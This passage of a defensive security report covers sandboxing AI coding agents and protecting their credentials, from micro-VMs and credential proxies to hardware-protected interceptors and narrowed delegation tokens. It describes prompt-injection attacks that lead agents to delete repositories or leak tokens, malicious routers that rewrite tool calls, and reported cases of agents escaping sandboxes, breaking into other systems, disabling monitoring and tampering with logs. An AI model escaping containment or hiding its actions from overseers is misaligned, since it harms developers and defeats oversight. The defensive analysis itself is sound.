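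Seccomp complements Landlock and namespaces, which can restrict access to specific files. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe seccomp as an allowlist for operations rather than data. It can permit or forbid opening files, but it can't allow the project's files while blocking the developer's SSH keys. The slides also warn that the sandbox gets access to everything in each folder a user shares with it. Sharing the home directory exposes tokens, SSH keys and configuration files, so the slides recommend sharing an empty directory instead.

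All of these mechanisms depend on the kernel working correctly, and the sandbox shares that kernel with the host. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a bug that lets an attacker write to the page cache (the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory) without passing any permission check. Such an attacker can bypass Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy on the same machine.

**Language runtimes** confine a program to the engine that runs it. The usual example for agents is WebAssembly, a compact program format whose programs can reach files or the network only through functions that the engine supplies. IronClaw gives its WebAssembly tools access to the agent's workspace and to an allowlist of web addresses. The tools still share the engine and the underlying kernel with the host. More importantly for a coding agent, this protection covers only programs compiled for WebAssembly, so the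 developer's test suite, with its compilers and shell scripts, would run outside it.

**Application-level virtualisation** runs an unmodified program against a substitute for the operating system. The main example is Google's gVisor. When a test script asks to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program without special privileges. This kernel also makes system calls to the host's kernel, but far fewer kinds of them. A bug in a rarely used part of Linux is therefore harder for the script to reach, because an attacker would usually have to break gVisor first. But gVisor is a large program with bugs of its own. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research documenting vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

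Writers on agent security have no settled name for this technique. Abdollahi and colleagues group gVisor and WebAssembly as "user-space runtimes". Eykholt and colleagues write about "application-level sandboxing", but they mean tools such as seccomp and bubblewrap (which sets up namespaces), and neither replaces the operating system. A buyer who reads that a product isolates agents "at the application level" should find out which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

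**Micro-VMs** give each job its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the agent's system calls. The processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's, and the host handles only requests to a few simulated devices, such as a disk. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, is the best-known program for running micro-VMs. To reach the host, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to find a fault in Firecracker, in the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, or in the processor.

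### Attack surface, cost and compatibility

| Technique | What an attacker has to break | Main cost | What runs in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel, through any permitted system call | Very little | Ordinary programs for the host's system |
| WebAssembly | The engine | Rebuilding each tool | Programs compiled for WebAssembly |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then usually the host's | Extra work on each system call | Most Linux programs |
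| Micro-VM | Firecracker, the host's virtualisation code or the processor | Memory and disk for a second system | Linux programs, on a host with hardware virtualisation |

Starting a virtual machine for one job now adds only a small delay. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, reproduces a comparison by the developers of Sandlock, a sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp. It lists start-up times of about 5 milliseconds for Sandlock, 200 for a container and 100 for Firecracker. These figures are rounded, come from developers with an interest in promoting Sandlock, and are not backed by an independent test. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Either delay is short compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

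gVisor's overhead comes from the work it adds to each system call, so a build that opens thousands of small files should slow down more than a long calculation. Ghosh calls the overhead measurable and cites a 2019 case study, which is old for software under active development.

Compatibility can determine the choice of sandbox before speed is considered. An agent in a Linux micro-VM on a Mac can't test a native macOS application, but one in a Seatbelt sandbox can. Some rented cloud machines don't offer hardware virtualisation, so they can't run Firecracker. These limits may be why the sandboxes that come with Claude Code and Codex use the host's kernel. Separate sandbox products have moved towards virtual machines. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 22 sandboxes for agents. By its classification, 12 give each job its own kernel, seven share the host's, and the other three use a language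 runtime or offer a choice.

Prasakis considers containers weaker than micro-VMs but doesn't rank micro-VMs against Seatbelt, because the answer depends on what the attacker can do. Isolation raises the skill an attacker needs, but some agents are now skilled enough to escape it. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents used misconfigurations and bugs to get out of both containers and virtual machines. Prasakis cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents found and chained several vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face.

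### The GitHub token in four configurations

The earlier pull request example shows what isolation and a proxy each contribute. Besides the GitHub token, the developer's laptop holds an SSH key and a file with her cloud password, neither of which this job needs. Suppose the failing test depends on a compromised library whose install script looks for credentials and sends them to an attacker's server.

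| | Neither | Proxy only | Isolation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Readable | Placeholder | Readable | Placeholder |
| SSH key and cloud password | Readable | Readable | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Project's source code | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Direct connection to the criminal's server | Works | Works | Depends on the sandbox's network rules | Blocked |

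With neither defence, the script reads all three credentials and sends them off, and nothing on the laptop interferes.

With only a proxy, the script finds a placeholder where the token used to be. But the SSH key and the cloud password are still on the disk, because the developer gave the proxy only the key that the job needed. The script can read them and connect straight to the criminal's server, ignoring the settings that direct web traffic to the proxy. NVIDIA's overview of the OpenShell sandbox also lists an agent reading local SSH keys as a threat that file restrictions have to stop. The script can read the real GitHub token too if the proxy runs under the developer's account and keeps its keys in a file that this account can read. In that case, the proxy fails Anderson's second requirement, that the mechanism must be tamper-proof.

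With only isolation, the developer runs the agent in a micro-VM that contains a copy of the project but not the SSH key or the cloud password. The agent can't open a pull request without the token, so she passes it in, and the script reads it as easily as it did on the laptop. If the micro-VM has an ordinary internet connection, the script sends the token to the criminal. If she allows connections only to GitHub, the package registry and the model provider, the script can still use the token to post a public GitHub comment containing the token itself. Cutting off the network entirely would keep the token in, but then the agent could neither call its model nor open the pull request.

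With both isolation and a proxy, the script finds a placeholder instead of the real token, finds no other keys, and can reach the internet only through the proxy. To steal the token, it has to escape from the micro-VM or find a fault in the proxy. The two measures do little to stop the script from reading the source code and trying to send it to a permitted destination, or from asking the proxy to use the token on its behalf.

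The combination also depends on what the developer shares with the micro-VM. If she mounts her home directory for convenience, the agent can again reach the SSH key and the cloud password.

### OpenShell's trapped socket calls

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents, combines an operating-system sandbox with a credential proxy. Its gateway takes the developer's policy and keys and starts a supervisor for each agent. The supervisor is the interceptor. The agent runs in a separate sandbox, where a small unprivileged program called the broker starts it as a child process.

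Abdollahi and colleagues describe a system in which seccomp suspends any system call that the agent, or a program it starts, makes to open a network connection. Seccomp then notifies the broker, which forwards the request to the supervisor to check against the policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the real connection, adds the credential and relays the data. The program needs no proxy settings because seccomp intercepts the system call. For files, the broker applies Landlock rules that limit the agent to listed paths.

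A fault in the broker alone would not let the agent onto the network, because OpenShell has a second barrier outside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's guide to good practice, OpenShell switches off networking for the agent's container when it runs on Docker or Podman, two programs for running containers, and leaves it a private socket to the supervisor. The policy refuses all outgoing connections until the owner lists permitted ones. The guide warns that the agent could leak files or conversation history to any permitted destination.

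For web requests and MCP calls, the supervisor can also allow the agent to read from a service but not write to it, according to NVIDIA's product page. The page also says that the supervisor substitutes a real credential only after the request has passed two checks, one on network access and one on the use of that credential.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier version of OpenShell in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that broke those restrictions would have found the policy and the keys in the same sandbox. In July 2026 Red Hat pointed out that the proxy and supervisor also shared a kernel with the agent, so a serious kernel bug would have defeated all of them together. NVIDIA's more recent documentation shows the sandbox and the supervisor as separate boundaries, with one authenticated channel between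 them.

Moving the supervisor into its own container doesn't fully answer Red Hat's objection, because containers on the same machine share its kernel. OpenShell can also run the agent in a micro-VM, which has its own kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues put the agent and the supervisor in separate hardware-protected virtual machines that the host can't read.

### Tracekit Box and its micro-VM without a network card

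Tracekit Box, an open-source system from Cygnux Labs, starts with a stricter form of isolation. Each job runs in its own Firecracker micro-VM, which has no network card. Its only connection to the host is vsock, a simple channel between a virtual machine and the machine it runs on. The host serves three ports on this channel. One carries commands and files from the host to the guest, one carries web traffic from the guest to a proxy on the host, and one delivers the start-up settings once and then closes.

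Ghosh treats everything inside the micro-VM as hostile, including the guest kernel and Tracekit Box's own helper program. He decided against a monitor inside the guest because hostile code with full rights could stop it or feed it false information. All checks therefore run on the host, at the few points where something leaves the micro-VM. A program called the signer must approve each command from the host, each outgoing connection and each changed file, and it adds each decision to a signed record. If the signer stops responding, Tracekit Box starts no more commands and opens no more connections.

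The developer would notice the difference mostly in how files move in and out of the micro-VM. Tracekit Box copies her project into it but leaves out any file that looks like a credential store and the .git directory, which holds the project's history and settings, so the agent can't simply push its fix from there. When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a patch, and the signer approves each file before Tracekit Box writes anything to her copy of the project. Changes to files that could run code later, such as GitHub Actions scripts, need her explicit consent. This blocks an attack that a proxy doesn't cover, in which an agent plants code that the developer's own machine later runs.

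Keys stay on the host, and the proxy replaces placeholders with them under strict rules. The proxy also looks up internet addresses, so the micro-VM sends no lookups of its own.

### What the tests of Tracekit Box covered

Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks with a real micro-VM, a real signer and real package downloads on a GitHub test machine. All 13 passed, in 28.5 seconds including the download of the system image. In one check, the micro-VM listed only the internal network interface that every Linux system has. In another, the micro-VM's copy of the project left out .env and .git, as intended. A command that would have shut down the signer never started. Three checks covered outgoing connections and two covered secrets. A separate test confirmed that the system refuses to start without a signer.

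Each check covers one typical case. Ghosh looked for unusual cases with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. He wrote 15 fuzz targets, most of them for the code that reads data from the guest. Each target tests for a stated property as well as for crashes. One tests that the command line in the signed record exactly matches the command that runs.

Fuzzing found nine faults, and Ghosh has fixed all of them. Six were in the proxy. The most serious involved an oddly formed web address inside a connection to an approved service. The proxy accepted the address and added the real key, and some services could then have passed the key on to another site. The signed record would have named only the approved service. In another fault, the code that reads patches interpreted certain lines differently from Git, so the signer could have approved a different change from the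 one Git would apply.

The micro-VM would not have stopped an attacker from using these faults. The proxy has to read whatever the guest sends, so a hostile program can attack it without escaping the micro-VM. Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse and test the whole mechanism, also applies here. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code, excluding tests, which is much less than an operating system but still a lot to verify. Its guarantees also depend on Firecracker and the host's kernel.

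Tracekit Box doesn't yet use Firecracker's jailer, which Ghosh calls the most important missing piece. The jailer is a program that confines Firecracker itself, so an attacker who escapes the micro-VM is still restricted. Firecracker currently runs under the same account as the host program that handles the real keys, and only a seccomp filter restricts Firecracker. An escape could therefore expose the keys the design is supposed to protect.

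Nobody has put a capable agent in a Tracekit Box and told it to escape. The checks are scripted attacks by the system's author, which are no substitute for an opponent that looks for weaknesses. Ghosh also hasn't measured how much the system slows a job down. In all the runs he reports, the signer ran under the same account as the rest of the system, so another program on that account could have forged entries, although the agent could not.

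His comparison with other products lists OpenShell and three other agent sandboxes as failing to keep keys out of the sandbox. The OpenShell entry needs correcting, because NVIDIA's current documentation and Abdollahi and colleagues both describe its supervisor as holding the keys outside the sandbox.

### How many developers use a sandbox

Many developers don't isolate their AI agents. Before building SideKernel, a micro-VM sandbox for Macs, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Twenty-six of the 68 (38.2%) were running their agents in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried.

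The sample is small and unrepresentative. Prasakis recruited people through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and course forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech, where he studied. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He therefore expects the real share of sandbox users to be much lower, and he treats the survey as an informal signal.

However, 7 of the 35 people who said they had never used an isolated environment gave as a reason that their coding agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If they had that sandbox switched on, they were using isolation, and the share of respondents who had used it rises to nearly half. The question seems to have measured the use of separate sandbox products better than the use of isolation in general.

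Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, as did 6 of the 7 people who had given up on sandboxes. Current and former users complained most about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files with the host. These problems are hard to avoid because a sandbox works by separating the agent from the developer's tools, network and files.

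SideKernel is designed to remove as much of this friction as possible. It automatically gives the agent access to the current folder, copies in the user's Claude Code settings, and makes network ports that open in the sandbox available on the Mac. SideKernel and Docker's sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests of convenience features, and three other products each passed 12. Prasakis wrote the tests and one of the products, and the tests check whether features exist, not whether the sandboxes are secure. SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review.

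Some of SideKernel's shortcuts weaken the isolation. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder, and a malicious agent can offer a harmful service to the Mac through a forwarded port. A switch blocks all outgoing traffic except to Claude's own service, but it can't allow a few more destinations. The credential proxy so far handles only Claude's credentials. To let an agent in SideKernel open a pull request, a developer would have to leave internet access open and put her GitHub token inside the sandbox, where a compromised library could read it and send it anywhere.

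## The case for not trusting the host either

A credential proxy and a sandbox both depend on the security of the host they run on. Jin and colleagues exclude attackers with administrator rights from CapSeal's threat model, and Tracekit Box relies on the host's kernel. Some researchers think this places too much trust in the host. An interceptor holds every key and often every message, and it has to read whatever a hostile agent sends. Abdollahi and colleagues add that an agent that escapes its sandbox may reach its monitoring software. They report that audits after recent incidents found that agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

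These researchers would use hardware to protect the interceptor from the host as well as from the agent. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how interceptors fail in practice.

### Routers that can rewrite a tool call

The clearest evidence of hostile intermediaries comes from LLM API routers, services that sit between an agent and the companies that run the models. A developer points her agent at the router's address and pays one bill, and the router forwards each request to a provider through its own account. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a router can read this traffic without a break-in, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. The router therefore holds the prompt, the tool output and the model's reply in readable form, much as a credential proxy does when it decrypts a request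 to add a key.

The agent also can't tell whether a reply is the one the provider sent. If the model asks to install a common package, the router can substitute a malicious one with a nearly identical name, and the scaffold will install it on the developer's laptop. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that a router that tampers with a coding agent's replies can change the repository as well as the text a developer reads.

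In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious behavior in 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and in 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Two routers attacked only under chosen conditions to avoid detection. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one used the researchers' private key to take cryptocurrency.

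Nine of 428 routers is about 2%. The sample consists of resellers and free services, so the rate is weak evidence about the gateways that large companies buy under contract. Within the sample, 2% is probably too low, because a router that misbehaves only after a trigger looks harmless in a short test.

An honest router can also expose its customers if it forwards their requests through a key or relay that someone else controls. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens of model output. They also set up poorly secured decoys, which attracted 2 billion billed tokens of traffic. That traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions, and 401 sessions were running in a mode that lets the agent act without approval.

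Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer could run on her own machine: a gate that blocks tool calls unless a policy allows them, a filter for unusual replies, and a permanent log of what the router returned. According to Xie and colleagues, the study found ways around each. For example, a gate that checks only web domains will allow a malicious package with a misspelled name, because it comes from the same registry as the real one. Checking replies also can't stop a router from copying a key out of a request.

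### Two ways into LiteLLM

A developer can avoid strangers' routers by running her own. LiteLLM is popular open-source software for this, and in the spring of 2026 attackers exploited it in two unrelated ways.

On 24 March, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both had a credential stealer in the file that runs the proxy server. The stealer looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what it found, and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address the project does not own. Willison (2026) lists the files the stealer collected, including .git-credentials, where Git may keep a developer's GitHub token.

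The attacker probably got in through a leaked key. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write that their automated build downloaded whatever version of Trivy, a security scanner, was current. They believe a compromised version ran in an environment that all the build steps shared. LiteLLM, whose product holds other people's keys, stored its own publishing keys there in environment variables, which any program in the build could read.

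Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure for the duration is more credible, since PyPI runs the index and breaks the time down into stages. The number of affected machines is unknown, because automated builds may download the same package many times. Many of the downloads came from programs that use LiteLLM as a library and never run it as a proxy.

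Ordinary precautions would have stopped this attack. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image specifies a fixed version of each dependency. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. Even a one-day cooldown would have kept both versions out.

The other attack exploited a fault in LiteLLM's own code. The proxy mishandled text from the request's authorisation header when it checked a caller's key, so an attacker could send commands to its database through a crafted header. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) warned on 30 April that attackers were already exploiting the fault. SecurityWeek, citing the security firm Sysdig, reported that the first attacks came 36 hours after a public database listed the fault. The attackers targeted three tables that held API keys,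 credentials for model providers and the proxy's settings.

Anyone who could reach the proxy's port could exploit this fault without logging in. An agent behind the proxy must be able to reach that port, so a micro-VM that could connect only to the proxy would not have blocked the attack. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected, including 1.83.0, which the project had released as the clean replacement after the March attack.

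### Gateways that keep what passes through them

An interceptor that handles model traffic may also store it. AI Agent Gateway, an open-source program from the security company Tuskira, keeps real credentials in an encrypted store and attaches them to calls that its policy allows. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* reports that the demo setup also saves the body of each model request and response, up to 1 MiB each, so that a console can display them. A team that leaves this on will accumulate copies of its source code, customer records and test output on the same gateway that handles its keys.

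One setting turns the storage off. Another default, which is easier to miss, affects profiles, the gateway's groups of permissions. Unless the team ties an agent's gateway key to one profile, the caller names its own in a header, so a thief with the key can request any profile. The demonstration files also allow connections to the host machine, a setting Tuskira tells users to remove before sharing the gateway. These defaults are reasonable for a trial on one laptop, but teams often keep the settings they started with.

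### What protected memory adds

A trusted execution environment protects against someone who controls the machine running the interceptor. It is a hardware-protected area, often a whole virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. A remote client can also check what software is loaded there before sending anything, through a process called attestation. The platform signs a hash of the software with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the client compares that hash with the one it expects.

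Xie and colleagues apply it to routers. Their system, AEGIS, runs an 851-line relay in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud, and the relay passes requests and replies along unchanged. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary machine. A helper program on the developer's laptop checks the signed hash and sends nothing if the check fails. The permitted provider addresses are part of the hashed program, so the operator can't send traffic elsewhere. In the researchers' tests, all four types of attack from the study of malicious routers worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The relay added about 6 milliseconds per request.

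AEGIS protects the developer's messages from the router, but the operator still learns the length and timing of each message and the number of tokens. The router's keys for the model providers also remain in storage on the operator's machine, so AEGIS does not protect them from the host.

Attestation proves which program is running, but that program may be malicious. A protected environment would have produced a valid hash for the malicious version of LiteLLM. Someone has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result has the same hash, which is practical for 851 lines but hard for a full gateway. Xie and colleagues suggest giving this job to a coding agent. They planted ten faults in the relay's code and tried two agents, one of which found eight faults and the other all ten. This was a small pilot with faults the researchers had chosen, and a skilled attacker would hide a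 fault more carefully.

### Airlock's two virtual machines

AEGIS assumes a hostile operator and an honest model. Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues built at Imperial College London and Microsoft, assumes that the agent and the host are both hostile and may work together. It runs the agent in one hardware-protected virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor, the interceptor that holds the keys, in another. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which a small layer of trusted firmware controls the memory of protected virtual machines. The host still starts these virtual machines and allocates their processor time.

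For the developer's pull request, Airlock would work as follows:

1. Each virtual machine has a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its starting software. The firmware checks that the policies match and gives the pair a block of memory that only they can use. It then removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can change these rules afterwards.
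2. The developer gives the supervisor's machine her GitHub token, a list of permitted network destinations and a list of permitted file paths. The agent starts in the other machine with a fake token.
3. The agent runs the command that opens the pull request. OpenShell's broker, which runs in the agent's machine, passes the connection attempt to the supervisor, here through the shared memory.
4. The supervisor checks the destination and the HTTP method against the developer's policy. An audit service records the connection in Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
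5. Once the ledger has returned a signed receipt, the supervisor's machine opens the connection through its own network card. The supervisor replaces the fake token with the real one and relays the reply.

Files travel by a similar route. The agent's machine has no disk, so when the test suite opens a source file, the request goes through the shared memory to the supervisor's machine, which checks the path and serves the file. The audit service records these accesses too, but sends them to the ledger every two seconds so the agent doesn't have to wait.

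The two virtual machines also have to notify each other when a message is ready. Virtual machines normally do this through the host, which could then watch or forge the notifications, so the researchers changed Arm's firmware to deliver them directly.

Suppose the compromised library's install script escapes from its container and takes over the kernel of the agent's machine. There are still only two ways out, one for network connections and one for files, and the supervisor's machine checks both. The script can't log in to the supervisor's machine, which opens connections to the agent's machine but accepts none from it. Even if the script also took over the host, it couldn't read the real token, because the hardware protects the supervisor's memory.

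### What Airlock promises

Airlock is designed to enforce the developer's policy on network and file requests even after the agent has full control of its own virtual machine. The agent can't read the real credentials, and the supervisor uses them only for requests that the policy allows. The host can't read or alter messages between the two machines, and the agent can't change the audit log.

Airlock makes two weaker guarantees in case it fails. If the agent finds another way onto the network, it gets there without any credentials. If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, he gets the keys and can approve anything, but he can't rewrite entries already in Microsoft's ledger. The log loses at most the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups.

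These promises depend on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for them to hold. Airlock takes the host out of this base but still relies on the processor, Arm's firmware with the researchers' changes, and everything in the supervisor's machine. That machine contains a Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines, the programs that serve files and connections, and the audit service. The researchers wrote about 12,600 lines of code, some of which runs outside the trusted base. But a Linux kernel alone is far too large for anyone to analyse completely, so Airlock doesn't meet Anderson's third requirement.

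A fault like the one in LiteLLM's key check would be just as useful to an attacker if it were in Airlock's supervisor, because the hardware protects the supervisor's memory from other software but not from bugs in the supervisor itself.

Abdollahi and colleagues also list threats that Airlock doesn't cover:

- **Misuse of permitted services**, such as posting private code to GitHub.
- **Physical attacks**, and faults in the processor or firmware.
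- **Denial of service.** The host decides when each virtual machine runs, so it can stop them both.
- **Some covert channels**, which are ways to pass information through something not meant to carry it. The host has to simulate a few hardware settings for the agent's machine, and an agent working with the host could encode data in how it accesses them, or in the timing.
- **Stored data.** The design doesn't stop someone from reading the disk or restoring an old copy of it. The researchers tried adding a protected file system, which cut the speed of large reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second on hardware with no built-in support for encryption.

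### Measurements on a development board

When the researchers built Airlock, no commercial processor supported the Arm feature it needs. They checked that the system worked in an emulator and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, an inexpensive development board. Software on the board imitates the protected area, so the measurements give a rough idea of the slowdown but can't show that the hardware would keep a hostile host out. The researchers argue that Airlock is secure based on its design, and they didn't report any attempt to break in.

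| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Median round trip for a notification between the two machines | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | Two programs in one virtual machine | 51–70% lower |
| Throughput for small file writes, each saved to disk at once | Direct access to the disk | 35% lower |
| Average time for an agent's task | 85.7 seconds, OpenShell in one virtual machine | 91.4 seconds |
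| The same, with the audit log | 85.7 seconds | 95.0 seconds |

The notifications are faster only in comparison with two protected machines that signal each other through the host, since an ordinary sandbox doesn't have that step. Even after the large drop in socket throughput, the slowest result was 4.1 gigabits per second, more than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card can carry.

Times for complete tasks matter more to a developer. The researchers gave OpenClaw 12 tasks and ran each six times on each system. Airlock increased the average time by 7%, or 11% with the audit log, mainly because each new encrypted connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for the ledger. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, which hid much of the extra work on the board.

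These averages are fairly noisy. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Airlock, because its agent had two processor cores and the agent in the ordinary set-up could use three. The researchers did not check whether the agents' answers were correct.

### Where the extra hardware pays

A small proxy on a separate computer may be enough to protect credentials from a model that has followed a stranger's instructions. Such a model can only send requests, and its placeholder is equally useless whether the real token is in protected memory or on an ordinary server. Even an agent that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the host won't find the keys there. It would have to attack the proxy over the network, just as it would have to attack Airlock's supervisor through shared memory.

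| Threat | Small proxy on a separate machine | Interceptor in protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model posts its environment in public | Only a placeholder leaks | Only a placeholder leaks |
| Agent takes over its own host | Keys stay out of reach | Keys stay out of reach |
| Operator or intruder controls the interceptor's host | Keys and messages exposed | Protected, if the hardware holds |
| Fault in how the interceptor reads requests | Keys exposed | Keys exposed |
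| Malicious update to the interceptor | Keys exposed | Keys exposed, unless someone has checked the code behind the hash |
| Agent misuses a permitted service | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Hardware-protected memory makes the clearest difference when someone else controls the machine that runs the interceptor. A hospital that rents a server for its agents has to trust the cloud company's staff and the company's ability to keep intruders out. A developer who uses a third-party router has to trust its operator with everything the agent reads. Protected memory reduces both risks, although the developer could also avoid the router by connecting directly to the model provider.

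Protecting a single machine that has to run both a capable agent and its interceptor may also be worthwhile, because an agent that escapes from its virtual machine can reach both the keys and the logs. Airlock is designed for this case, including on laptops and phones. For most developers, though, the practical problems are the ones that affected LiteLLM, and they can address those today by pinning dependency versions, installing security updates promptly and choosing a proxy with less code.

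Availability also limits the choice. AEGIS already runs on hardware that anyone can rent from Amazon, but Airlock needs changes to the processor's firmware. Abdollahi and colleagues say that bringing Airlock to the protected virtual machines on existing AMD and Intel processors would require both companies' cooperation.

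## The case for limiting what a credential can do

A proxy, a micro-VM and protected memory can all work as designed and still not stop an agent from deleting a developer's repository. Suppose her GitHub token permits deletion, and a stranger files a bug report instructing any agent that reads it to delete the repository. The agent sends GitHub a deletion request, and the proxy adds the real token as it would for any other request. GitHub then deletes the repository, even though the stranger never learned the token.

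Some engineers therefore focus less on where a key is stored than on what it permits. They would give an agent only the permissions it needs for one job, have those permissions expire soon after the job ends, and have software outside the model check each use.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the debugging output to overwrite the billing records.

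Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made and rejects them all. It couldn't refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using.

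His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the output there.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. In the GitHub example, the stranger is the user, and the agent and its proxy together are the deputy. An ordinary employee can also confuse an agent without any hidden text. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), for example, an employee asks a company's agent for all employee salaries. The agent can read the personnel database but the employee can't,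 so the agent should refuse.

Agents make the confusion harder to trace. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the model that chooses an action, the person who requested the job, the software that holds the key and the service that receives the request may all be separate. They treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text leads to actions taken with a person's authority.

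Capabilities help an agent less than they would have helped Hardy's compiler. The compiler would have used each capability as its programmers intended, and they knew which file was for statistics and which was for the user's output. A manipulated model may use any capability it holds for the attacker's purpose, so limiting how many it holds is very important.

### Scope, lifetime and holder

Limiting the token's scope is the most direct protection against the deletion. If the developer's token can only read code, push branches and open pull requests in one repository, GitHub will refuse requests to delete that repository or any other. Ganesan traces the 2025 leak through GitHub's MCP server to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. But a narrow token still permits harm within the job, because an agent that can push code can push a back door.

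Giving a credential a short life mainly protects against stolen copies. A token that expires in ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it later in an old transcript, but a manipulated agent can delete a repository with one request while the token is still valid. Limiting the number of uses does more to restrain the agent itself. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) includes a sample banking policy in which a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once, so an agent can't use it for a second payment.

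Engineers can also bind a token to its holder. Under DPoP, an extension to OAuth, the client signs a fresh proof for each request with its private key. The service checks the proof against the public key named in the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Mutual TLS gives the same protection by binding the token to a certificate that the client presents when it connects. The developer's GitHub token is a bearer credential, so it lacks this protection.

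None of this helps when the rightful holder misuses the token. *Proof-of-Continuity* points out that proof of possession does not tie the use of a token to the request that justified it. An agent following a stranger's instructions signs its proofs with the right key, so the service accepts them.

### One token across two delegations

Agents often pass parts of a job to other agents, and in many systems they pass on their full authority too. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, propose a rule for narrowing it. A parent grant *p* may produce a child grant *c* only if:

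- purpose(*c*) is the same as purpose(*p*) or a part of it
- operations(*c*) ⊆ operations(*p*)
- data(*c*) ⊆ data(*p*)
- destinations(*c*) ⊆ destinations(*p*)
- depth(*c*) < depth(*p*), where depth is the number of further delegations allowed

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the child's list must also be in the parent's. AgentCap applies similar limits to time and number of calls, neither of which may grow. Suppose the developer's coding agent asks a second agent to prepare the pull request, and the second agent asks a third to check the changed code. With limits of both kinds, one token might narrow as follows:

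| | Coding agent | Pull-request agent | Code checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | The developer's project | The same | The same |
| Operations | Read, push branches, open pull requests | Read, open pull requests | Read |
| Expires after | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Calls allowed | 200 | 20 | 5 |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the checker follows an instruction in a code comment to delete the repository, the request fails because the checker can only read. The checker can't create a more powerful token either, because it has no delegations left. The pull-request agent can delegate, but a child token with permission to delete would fail the test on operations.

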